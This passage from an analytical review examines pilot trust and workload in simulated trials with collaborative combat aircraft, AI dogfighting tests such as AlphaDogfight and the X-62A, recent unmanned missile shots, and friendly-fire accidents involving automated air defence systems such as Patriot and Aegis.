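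The experimenters controlled whether the scores were accurate. In mission 2 they were right about all five contacts, and in mission 4 they were wrong about all five. Mission 1 began with three wrong and ended with two right, and mission 3 began with three right and ended with two wrong. (The paper's description of its method gives a different schedule for missions 3 and 4. This version, from its results, is more plausible, because under the other one a mission with no accurate scores would have earned some of the highest trust.)

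Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each mission. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, where the scores were correct for eight contacts out of ten, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4, where they were correct for two. Participants also followed more of the recommendations and identified more contacts correctly in missions 2 and 3.

Trust depended on the order of the errors as well as their number. Missions 1 and 3 differed by only one accurate recommendation, but trust was significantly higher in mission 3, which began well. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust for the rest of a mission. That may be right, but part of the effect could come from averaging the ratings. Participants learned about the fifth contact near the end of the mission and had little time left to change their rating, so early results counted for more in the average. If the anchoring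 is real, an enemy could exploit it by letting a pilot's first few attacks hit real radars and keeping the best decoys for later.

Automation bias may not fully explain the drop in correct identifications. A participant who attacked a decoy because its score was 85 percent may have trusted the software too much, or may just have been obeying the rules. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenters would need to know who opened the individual sensor readings before attacking, and whether the readings revealed the error.

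Workload had less effect than expected. In two of the missions, including mission 1, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to fly around them. Participants who reported a higher workload in mission 1 identified fewer contacts correctly, but the other missions showed no clear relationship. Scielzo and Lin suspect that the boats were not distracting enough.

In another experiment, described in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, experienced fighter pilots watched four simulated CCA for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one to strike a ground target. Including an unreliable aircraft did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust.

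The two results may be compatible. CAE's software merged the readings from four aircraft into one score, so a wrong score cast doubt on all four. When pilots can see which aircraft is performing badly, they can distrust that one and rely on the rest. This would be a reason to show pilots where an identification came from, even if the display usually gives a single combined answer.

*Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022), a Mitchell Institute report, also addresses how to earn pilots' trust, but offers expert judgement rather than trial results. Penney, a former F-16 pilot, expects pilots to manage collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) much as they would lead a formation of crewed aircraft, and argues that "teaming must be built in from the very beginning." Otherwise, in C4ISRNET's summary of the argument, pilots might not fully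 trust their unmanned wingmen. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*, Penney criticised the Air Force for giving too little priority to teaming while it rushed to develop the aircraft.

CAE's results support the idea that first impressions matter, but only within a mission. Trust seemed to reset when the next mission began, so early failures did not appear to put pilots off CCA permanently. But four short missions in one afternoon are a poor guide to a squadron's opinion of an aircraft after a year. Maximising trust is also the wrong goal, because participants who distrusted the software in mission 4 were right to, and a better interface would have helped them distrust it sooner.

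### Moving tasks between pilot and machine

In the trials so far, the division of work mostly stayed fixed during a mission. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator called STAR-SKY for studying how to change this division in flight. The work is by researchers at the French company Thales, the French air force academy's research centre and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

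The participant flies a simulated Rafale fighter, strikes several ground targets, refuels in the air and avoids missiles and forbidden airspace. A drone supplies information that the participant must mark on a map. In the *reference* mode, the participant navigates without help. In the *manual* mode, they can switch on an autopilot that controls altitude and heading. In the *dynamic* mode, an AI recommends taking over and, if the participant accepts, can fly the aircraft to its next objective.

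In a first test, each participant flew every mode twice, with these average results:

| Measure | Reference | Manual | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64.37% | 81.25% | 88.75% |
| Missed strikes | 33.33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Time (minutes) | 10.44 | 10.50 | 9.25 |
| Workload, NASA-TLX (out of 20) | 14.37 | 13.37 | 12.62 |
| Alertness, self-rated (out of 5) | 2.75 | 3 | 4.37 |
| Complexity of the situation, from SART (out of 20) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 11.62 |

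The dynamic mode did better on every measure. Alertness rose, though the out-of-the-loop problem would lead one to expect it to fall. Having to answer the AI's recommendations may have kept participants engaged, much as voluntary handoffs improved comprehension among the Army aviators in Vogl and colleagues' experiment.

These averages appear to come from very few flights. Paul and colleagues do not give the number of participants, but most of the averages are exact multiples of one eighth, as they would be if four people had each flown every mode twice. With three targets per flight, each mode would have had 24 strikes, and the missed strikes would number eight, three and two. The dynamic mode's advantage over the ordinary autopilot would then be one strike.

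Practice may also have helped, because the mission stayed the same apart from details such as map coordinates and radio frequencies. If participants flew the modes in the order the paper lists them, they always flew the dynamic mode last. The dynamic mode also changed two things at once. The AI asked before taking over, and it could do more than the autopilot, so either change might explain the gain.

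The awareness result is weaker still, because the test reports only one part of SART, how complex the situation seemed. A lower complexity rating would not show that the pilot understood more, since the situation may seem simpler because the AI has dealt with part of it or because the pilot has stopped noticing part of it.

STAR-SKY's automation also covers only the flying. The Rafale's pilot remains responsible for every strike, so the three modes are more like different autopilots than different rules for attack. The designers want to keep a human in the loop, but they envisage that the AI may bypass the human and take direct control in time-critical situations. They have not yet reported a test of this feature. It deserves testing before any other, because the AI would take over when the pilot has the least time to notice that it is wrong.

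### The trials compared

| Trial | Crew | Unmanned aircraft | What varied | Awareness measure | Workload or trust measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QinetiQ, 2007 | One Tornado pilot | 4 (3 simulated) | Demonstration, with the pilot authorising attacks | None reported | None reported | One pilot could direct four aircraft |
| Apache | 10 pilots, in crews of two | 1 | With a drone, or an estimate for flying without one | SART, observers' ratings, gaze | Bedford scale | Tolerable workload, but some missiles fired outside limits |
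| German Air Force | 8 pilots | Several UCAVs, sometimes with a swarm of about 10 | Scenario, mix of aircraft, and permission to attack in an area | Questions at debriefing | NASA-TLX | With area permission, 6 of 8 could not recall the missile systems |
| Iowa | Pilots monitoring their own aircraft | None | With or without an attention aid | Gaze and head position | Workload and trust | The aid raised performance and trust, and lowered workload |
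| CAE | 14 pilots, 14 novices | 4 | Accuracy of recommendations, and an extra task | None | NASA-TLX and trust ratings | Trust of 3.82 with mostly accurate advice, 2.37 with mostly wrong advice |
| STAR-SKY | Probably 4 participants | 1 drone | Three modes of flying assistance | SART, reported as complexity | NASA-TLX | Best performance when the AI recommended taking over |

None of these trials compared pilots' awareness across levels of autonomy that included the decision to release a weapon. The German trial came closest because it gave the UCAVs authority to attack within an area. But the version it can be compared with also added a swarm of decoys, and the researchers did not test awareness the same way in both. STAR-SKY compared three modes but automated only the flying. CAE had participants choose targets, but the CCA had the same authority in every mission, and nobody measured awareness.

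In the missing experiment, pilots would fly the same mission with the same four CCA under three rules: approving each attack, holding a veto, or approving an area in advance. The simulation would pause occasionally for pilots to answer questions about the targets, and the software would sometimes misidentify one.

Such a trial would be harder to run because realistic errors are rare. Suppose eight pilots fly six missions each, as in Germany, with five contacts per mission, for a total of 240 contacts. If the software misidentifies one in 20, there will be 12 errors, or four under each of the three rules. That is far too few to show whether pilots catch more errors with approval than with a veto. Researchers can make errors more common (CAE's software was wrong on 10 of 20 contacts), but pilots then come to expect failures, as volunteers do in laboratory experiments.

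Small samples also make success look more certain than it is. All 48 German missions succeeded, but even if they had been independent, this result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent. They were not fully independent, because the same eight pilots flew them all, so the true rate could be higher.

The trials also lacked an opponent who adapts, because a fair comparison required the experimenters to control the enemy's behaviour. The German researchers kept the threats and timings fixed within each scenario, so pilots who returned with a different mix of aircraft faced the same defences again. CAE's experimenters decided in advance which confidence scores would be wrong, and turned the fishing boats hostile by hand. A real air defence crew could switch off its radar when a CCA approached, move the launcher to a schoolyard, or jam the data link while the pilot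 was considering an attack. It could also learn what the software recognises and build decoys to match, so that errors would cluster at the worst time for the pilot.

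## AI pilots and unmanned fighters in simulated combat and flight tests

Tests of AI pilots, first in simulators and then in real jets, measure how well software flies and fights, whereas the cockpit trials measured how well people command unmanned aircraft. Software has beaten expert pilots in simulated close combat. But in most of the tests it received the enemy's position from an outside source, so the results are better evidence of flying skill than of situational awareness.

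### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which computer programs flew simulated F-16s against each other and then against a human pilot. The trials prepared the way for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the programme in which software flies a pilot's own fighter. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulation and ran the contest. Eight teams entered, from the large manufacturer Lockheed Martin to small companies new to military work.

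The rules appear in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, an account of Lockheed Martin's entry. Each fight was one against one and lasted at most 300 seconds. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was:

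(3000 − d) / 2500

This gives 0 at 3,000 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft lost if its "health" ran out or it went below 1,000 feet, and a fight that ran out of time was a draw.

The best programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps those that earn a reward. An untrained program almost never gets an opponent into the cone, so one rewarded only for damage might never learn anything. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps along the way. They trained three programs for different parts of a fight and a fourth to choose which should fly at each moment. The winning company, Heron Systems, trained its program, Falco, in billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 other programs, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*.

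Falco beat Lockheed Martin's program by 16 kills to 4 in the final. It then fought a human pilot, call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. Falco won all five fights. It usually won early, by pointing its nose at the oncoming F-16 more accurately than Banger could. In the last fight, Banger held out longer by manoeuvring hard and taking the fight down to the minimum altitude. This was a sensible plan because Heron's programs had flown below the minimum in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials, but Falco stayed above it in this fight.

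Pope and colleagues report that their program, the runner-up, also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one exceptional program.

Some conditions helped the software. US training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and restrict head-on gunshots, but both aircraft routinely broke these limits. Banger had spent years obeying them and thought the software exploited the resulting habits. Banger also had advantages, sitting in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and so not having to endure the forces of a hard turn. The pilot could also learn from one fight to the next, which the rules did not allow Falco to do.

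### What a win with perfect information shows

The simulation gave every program the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude, rate of turn and remaining health, with no sensor errors. The human pilot's headset was meant to display equivalent information. Neither side had to find its enemy or judge whether its information was accurate. DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features.

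The simulation gave Falco all of perception, the first of Endsley's levels of situational awareness. It also provided most of the second, comprehension, because the only other aircraft was always the enemy. The third level, projection, was left to Falco, but it did not calculate where its opponent would go next. According to Benjamin Bell, Heron's lead developer, Falco used a learning method that does not need a model of what the other aircraft will do. Falco may have learned something equivalent to prediction, but the 5–0 score is not enough to tell whether it did.

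A small sensor error could have put the opponent outside the damage cone, which extended one degree to each side of the nose. At 3,000 feet, the cone's edge was about 52 feet from its centre. The smallest directional error that Costello and Xu gave their simulated sensors was three degrees, which puts the aim off by 157 feet at that distance. Software can reduce such errors by combining many measurements, but this works less well against an opponent who keeps turning.

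The AlphaDogfight trials also left out the decision to fire, since damage began automatically when an aircraft was at the right position and angle relative to its opponent. The trials therefore provide strong evidence that software can control a fighter more precisely than an expert, but almost no evidence about whether it can choose what to attack.

### The X-62A and its safety pilots

Flight tests followed with the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. AI software first controlled its flight path in December 2022, according to The Washington Times (2024). In the early flights it faced simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, and DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the behaviour seen in simulation.

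In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and ended with the two jets flying nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*. The Air Force and DARPA have not said who won.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. They could switch the AI off and fly the aircraft themselves, but did not need to during the dogfights. This is reassuring about the software, but it is weaker evidence that the pilots were an effective safeguard. At 1,200 miles an hour an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a pilot who waited for a clear mistake when the aircraft were closest would have had hardly any time to correct it. The gradual build-up from easy to dangerous manoeuvres probably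 protected the crews more than the ability to switch the AI off.

The team retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the flights overnight, so the pilots also faced the difficulty Endsley describes with software that keeps changing. Fortune (2024) reported that the X-62A had made only about two dozen similar flights by May 2024. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told reporters that "it's all guesswork" until you fly.

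In the live dogfights, as in the simulator, the software received its opponent's position. According to TWZ, a defence news site, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron of DARPA explained that both aircraft carried pods that formed a data link and passed each jet's state to the other. The software therefore did not have to find the F-16. This was a reasonable way to test flying safely at close range, but an enemy will not transmit its position to the software, and the flights, like AlphaDogfight, did not test perception.

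### When software has to use its own sensors

In April 2026, the X-62A took a step towards real perception in a test programme called HAVE HEAT, carrying an infrared search and track pod that finds aircraft by their heat. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an official Air Force account, reports that AI software used live data from the pod to direct the jet to intercept a flying target. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, reports 27 intercepts over eight flights against a T-38 training jet in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), but does not give the number of attempts.

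HAVE HEAT is the best flight evidence so far that AI can act on its own aircraft's view of a target. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* contrasts it with the 2023 dogfight, in which the jets shared data. Infrared sensors also work when an enemy jams radar, and they emit no signal that would reveal the aircraft. But they measure direction much better than distance, and heat alone does not show whose aircraft the target is. HAVE HEAT tested whether the AI could follow and intercept one target, but not whether it could pick out an enemy among friendly fighters and airliners.

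A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules that stop the AI from exceeding limits its users have set. These rules can act much faster than a safety pilot, but they only protect against dangers that somebody foresaw. The Air Force also plans to fit the X-62A with a radar, which would give the software the distance to a target as well as its direction.

Sensors matter even more in long-range combat, where the opponents may never see each other. If an enemy fighter flying at 300 metres a second drops off the radar for 20 seconds, it could be anywhere within six kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 113 square kilometres. The software has to estimate where the fighter might be, track how old that estimate is, and decide whether to search again with the radar, which could reveal its own aircraft's position.

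A simulation tests these skills only if it withholds the true positions and gives the software what its sensors would detect, including gaps, false contacts and late reports. Running the same program under both conditions would show how much its success depends on perfect information. In a hypothetical case, a program that won 90 of 100 fights with perfect information might win only 55 with realistic sensor data. The sensor-limited fights should also include friendly aircraft, because otherwise a program that shoots at everything it detects could score very well.

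### Two tests in December 2025

The X-62A always has people aboard. Unmanned aircraft have practised combat too, though usually with part of the battle simulated.

On 11 December 2025, the US Navy flew two BQM-177As, small jets that normally serve as targets, over a sea range in California. *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*, an official account from the Naval Air Systems Command, reports that Hivemind, a program made by the company Shield AI, piloted them. A virtual F/A-18 fighter led the jets and ordered them to defend certain patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter these areas, the jets responded as ordered.

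The enemies existed only in software, so no sensor on the BQM-177A drones could have detected them. The drones decided how to carry out the defence. The Navy does not mention any weapon release, real or simulated. One official called the drones "fully autonomous" but also mentioned a remote-control operator, who was too far away to see them. The test was new because the drones flew a whole mission out of the operator's sight.

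The Australian test that month was closer to real combat. An MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 radar-guided missile at a target drone over the Woomera range. A crewed E-7A radar surveillance aircraft was in charge of the MQ-28, and crewed Super Hornet fighters flew alongside. In Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*, Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the head of the Royal Australian Air Force, describes a handover of the target through the E-7A. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

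Boeing, which makes the MQ-28, called this the first time an autonomous aircraft had completed an air-to-air engagement with an AIM-120 missile. TurDef's *Boeing Australia’s MQ-28 Test Raises Key Autonomy Questions* objects that Boeing never showed that the MQ-28 had its own working radar. It argues that the engagement was not autonomous if the E-7A found and tracked the target. It adds that Boeing's video does not show a hit, although Breaking Defense reports that the missile struck the target. TurDef is not a neutral source, since it is a Turkish publication and compares the test unfavourably with one by Turkey's Kızılelma.

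Its question about the radar is still a good one, since neither Boeing nor the Australian government has disclosed which sensors tracked the target just before launch. But its conclusion is too strong, because an aircraft can fly autonomously and still use radar data from another platform, much as Wills proposed for networked forces. The test is evidence that an unmanned aircraft can complete an attack on a real target that people have assigned to it, but not that the MQ-28 can find or identify an enemy by itself.

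### Missile shots and a fighter pilot in command

Both American collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) have fired missiles, but neither shot was aimed at a real aircraft. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that the YFQ-44A fired an inert missile in July 2026 at a target that existed only as data. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target". Its radar had nothing in the sky to detect, so the missile presumably followed the position data it received.

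Before this shot, the Air Force flew the YFQ-44A with an inert missile to check how the aircraft handled. It then tested the data link between the aircraft and the weapon in simulation to make sure that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely.

General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired its first missile in a test that the Air Force announced on 30 November. The missile came from an internal weapons bay, and the target was again digital (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Carrying missiles inside keeps an aircraft harder to see on radar, so it can get closer to the enemy, where jamming is most likely to affect its data link.

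CCA flew beside crewed fighters during the summer of 2026, but the fighters' pilots did not control them. In early October, between the shots described above, an F-22 pilot controlled one in flight. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force's account that the pilot sent "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

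The F-22 test most closely resembles how the Air Force intends to use CCA. Data on the pilot matter most for this test, such as how long each order took and what the pilot missed while giving it, but the official description covers only what the aircraft did.

The table compares the five tests. Its entries rely on official statements, except for the account of how the YFQ-44A received its target, which comes from Anduril, the aircraft's manufacturer.

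| Test | Real | Simulated | Source of the target's position | What the aircraft did by itself | Who authorised the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, December 2025 | Two BQM-177As | The F/A-18 leader and two enemies | The simulation | Flew the mission and responded to intruders | No weapon release reported |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | All the aircraft, the missile and the target drone | Nothing reported | Handover through the E-7A, original sensor undisclosed | Adjusted its position and fired once authorised | Authorisation came from the E-7A |
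| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | The aircraft and an inert missile | The target | A track sent to Anduril's software | Carried out the firing sequence | A human operator |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Both aircraft | The combat tasks | Not described | Turned general orders into manoeuvres | No weapon release reported |
| YFQ-42A missile shot, November 2026 | The aircraft and the missile | The target | Digital data | Carried out the operator's commands | A human operator |

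None of the five tests clearly showed the unmanned aircraft finding its own target, and none publicly examined whether the operator would refuse a bad target. A simple way to check this would be to send the operator a few false tracks among the true ones, without warning, and count how many lead to an order to fire. This would add little danger if the target were digital and the missile inert.

### From single aircraft to large exercises

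In November 2026, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind had flown the Air Force's CCA in formation for the first time and had carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. In December, four CCA were taking part in the largest CCA evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

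The Air Force also planned to try CCA with other crewed aircraft and equipment in a large exercise, Emerald Flag, Trevithick reported in September (*USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, 2026).

When two CCA detect an object from different directions, their software has to work out whether they have found one aircraft or two. If it wrongly merges two tracks, an enemy may disappear from the picture, or a friendly aircraft may be labelled as an enemy. If it wrongly splits one track, the pilot may send two missiles at one target, believing there are two. Either error spreads to the whole group when the aircraft share data.

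A crowded exercise is a good place to look for such errors because the organisers know where every friendly aircraft is. They could compare the true positions with the picture in the CCA's software and with what the pilots believed at the same moment. This would measure both machine and human awareness, which no single missile shot can do. Formation flying alone is weaker evidence, since friendly aircraft can share their positions over a link, as the X-62A and the F-16 did.

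### What users say about the workload

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned a conference that operators already face more mental work than they can handle. Cropsey said of a future force with CCA that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Cropsey thinks the remedy is to make a complicated battle simple for the user, as a phone hides its electronics behind a touchscreen that anyone can use.

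Cropsey's warning is an official's judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from someone with reason to speak well of the programme. It also contrasts with the simulator trials, in which German pilots commanded several aircraft without feeling overwhelmed. Those pilots used a purpose-built cockpit and faced a limited number of threats, whereas Cropsey was describing a future in which data arrives from nearly every sensor in the force.

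How bad the problem gets will depend on the number of aircraft. Proposals have ranged from three to eight CCA per crewed fighter. The larger teams probably need software that lets a pilot command the group as a unit, as the German pilots did with their swarm.

One weakness of the phone comparison is that a caller learns of a wrong number as soon as a stranger answers, while a pilot who approves the wrong target may not find out until after the missile has hit, if at all. Cropsey wants the decision to be "largely intuitive", but a display that makes good attacks feel obvious can do the same for bad ones, as when CAE's software gave decoys high confidence scores. A better display would be simple most of the time but make attacks harder to approve when the evidence is thin or contradictory.

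Michael Atwood, a vice president of General Atomics, said on a podcast that the Air Force's combat command at first wanted detailed control through a tablet. He flew in a jet with one and said "it was really hard to fly the airplane, let alone the weapon system", while also thinking about where another aircraft was and what it would do next. TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets* quotes the remark as part of growing evidence that tablets burden pilots.

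This is one person's experience, and Atwood's company, General Atomics, sells aircraft that are worth more if they need little supervision. But it had also experimented with tablet controls, so Atwood was not simply criticising a rival's product. The account fits what Durbin and Hicks saw in the Apache simulator, where gunners who also had to manage a drone missed radio calls even though another pilot was flying.

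John Clark, the head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, which develops advanced aircraft, said tablets were perhaps the fastest way to begin experimenting but not necessarily the final answer. The company was considering several alternatives, including controls that don't use a tablet.

Another way to reduce the pilot's workload is to have someone who isn't flying direct the unmanned aircraft. In a Lockheed Martin test with the University of Iowa, a "battle manager" riding in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which then worked together to defeat two mock enemies using simulated sensors and weapons. The company said this was the third test in a series and the first in which a person in the air oversaw the AI in real time. The test shows the arrangement can work, but the company did not report the manager's workload or compare it with that of a pilot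 doing both jobs. The F-22, the first fighter due to command CCA in service, also has no second seat for a dedicated manager.

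## Accidents with automated weapons under human supervision

No public test has shown whether the operator of an unmanned combat aircraft would reject a wrong target. Air defence crews have had to make such decisions in war for decades. Their systems detect and classify an approaching object, then recommend or launch an attack, often within seconds, while people supervise. Some crews have destroyed airliners or aircraft from their own side, and inquiries into these accidents describe in detail what the people in charge knew.

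*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how an automated air defence system works. A radar detects an object, and a computer calculates its speed and course and compares them with the flight paths of friendly and civilian aircraft. Some systems also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them. In manual mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the launch, an arrangement called "human in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires by itself and the operator has only a short time to veto the launch, which is called "human on the loop".

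A pilot approving a shot by a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) would, like an air defence operator, have to judge a label that software has produced, with little time and usually no direct view of the target. There is also much more experience with air defence systems than with CCAs, since at least 89 states operate them.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, traces two accidents in 2003 to how the Army used its automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles that was meant to fight at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely. When it entered service in the 1980s, the Army told crews not to use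 automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step, so crews switched it on. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. It then cut its crews' training and experience.

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. As one began its descent, a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight towards them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

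The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have, so it mislabelled the descending Tornado as one. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

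The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the label, but the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The missile battery could not try the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it.

The crew also lacked outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that the machine made its own decisions. The Cove, an Australian Army website, adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew who knew the two jets were flying as a pair would have been more likely to override the label.

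The published accounts leave the operating mode unclear. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that somebody approved the launch. Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode, in which case it would have fired unless the crew intervened. Either way, a minute was long enough for the crew to question the label, but they had little information to check it against.

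The inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into IFF failures and closer coordination of airspace use. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit should warn of every kind of IFF failure. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

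### The Navy F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to "ready". Hawley explains that commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also misidentified it. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the centre ordered two launches.

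Agreement between observers is strong evidence only if they make errors independently. Suppose two batteries each mistake one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will misidentify the same aircraft in only one case in a million. But if both run the same faulty software, the second may repeat nearly every error of the first. Four CCA that share a signal library could repeat one another's errors in the same way.

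Hawley gives a different account of the launch, in which interference with the radar had created a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then looked for a target with its own seeker and found White's aircraft.

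If Hawley is right, the safeguard set off the attack. The officer had authority over the weapon and gave an order, but did not decide to fire. To avoid the mistake, the officer needed to know which mode the batteries were in. Information about the target would not have revealed this. Endsley thinks people need more of this awareness of the system, as opposed to the surroundings, as autonomy rises.

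### What investigators wanted changed

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success, but found three shortcomings behind the accidents. The military's encrypted IFF worked very poorly, as exercises had already shown. Air defence units lacked a common picture, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

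Software that identifies almost every aircraft correctly can still be wrong about a large share of the targets it proposes to shoot when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. According to the board, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft.

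Operators can allow for misclassification only if they are told about it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army, traces the problem to long before the war. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but operators' training did not cover these warnings. An Army board criticised that training as "rote drills" and considered the weapon too lethal for crews with so little training. Hawley found automation bias among the operators but cautioned against blaming them much, because they had done what the Army taught them.

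The Air Force, which controls Patriot units' engagements, responded immediately by taking away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can get permission to fire. The Army later taught crews to question the system's labels, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

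The Defense Science Board also mentions a less familiar accident from the same war, in which a crewed US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile site. An unmanned aircraft searching for launchers could make the same mistake.

### When the data were right

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the main error when the cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked air and sea targets and controlled its weapons. Bode and Watts recount that the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark after the captain decided not to engage it. The Navy had since given captains more freedom to fire. The Vincennes crew linked the airliner to the gunboats, mistook it for an F-14 fighter and fired missiles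 at it, killing all 290 people on board.

Navy investigators found from the ship's recordings that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members had told the captain that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

More human control would not have corrected the error aboard the Vincennes, but a computer that announced "contact climbing" might have. This weakens any general claim that people are the safeguard against dangerous machines. It is safer when people and machines can catch each other's mistakes, but nothing on the ship made the crew compare what they believed with what the system had measured.

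### The Gettysburg and its own aircraft

The clearest recent case occurred in the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser was directing air defence for the carrier, which the Houthis had attacked with drones and missiles. One crew ejected just before a missile hit their jet. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet.

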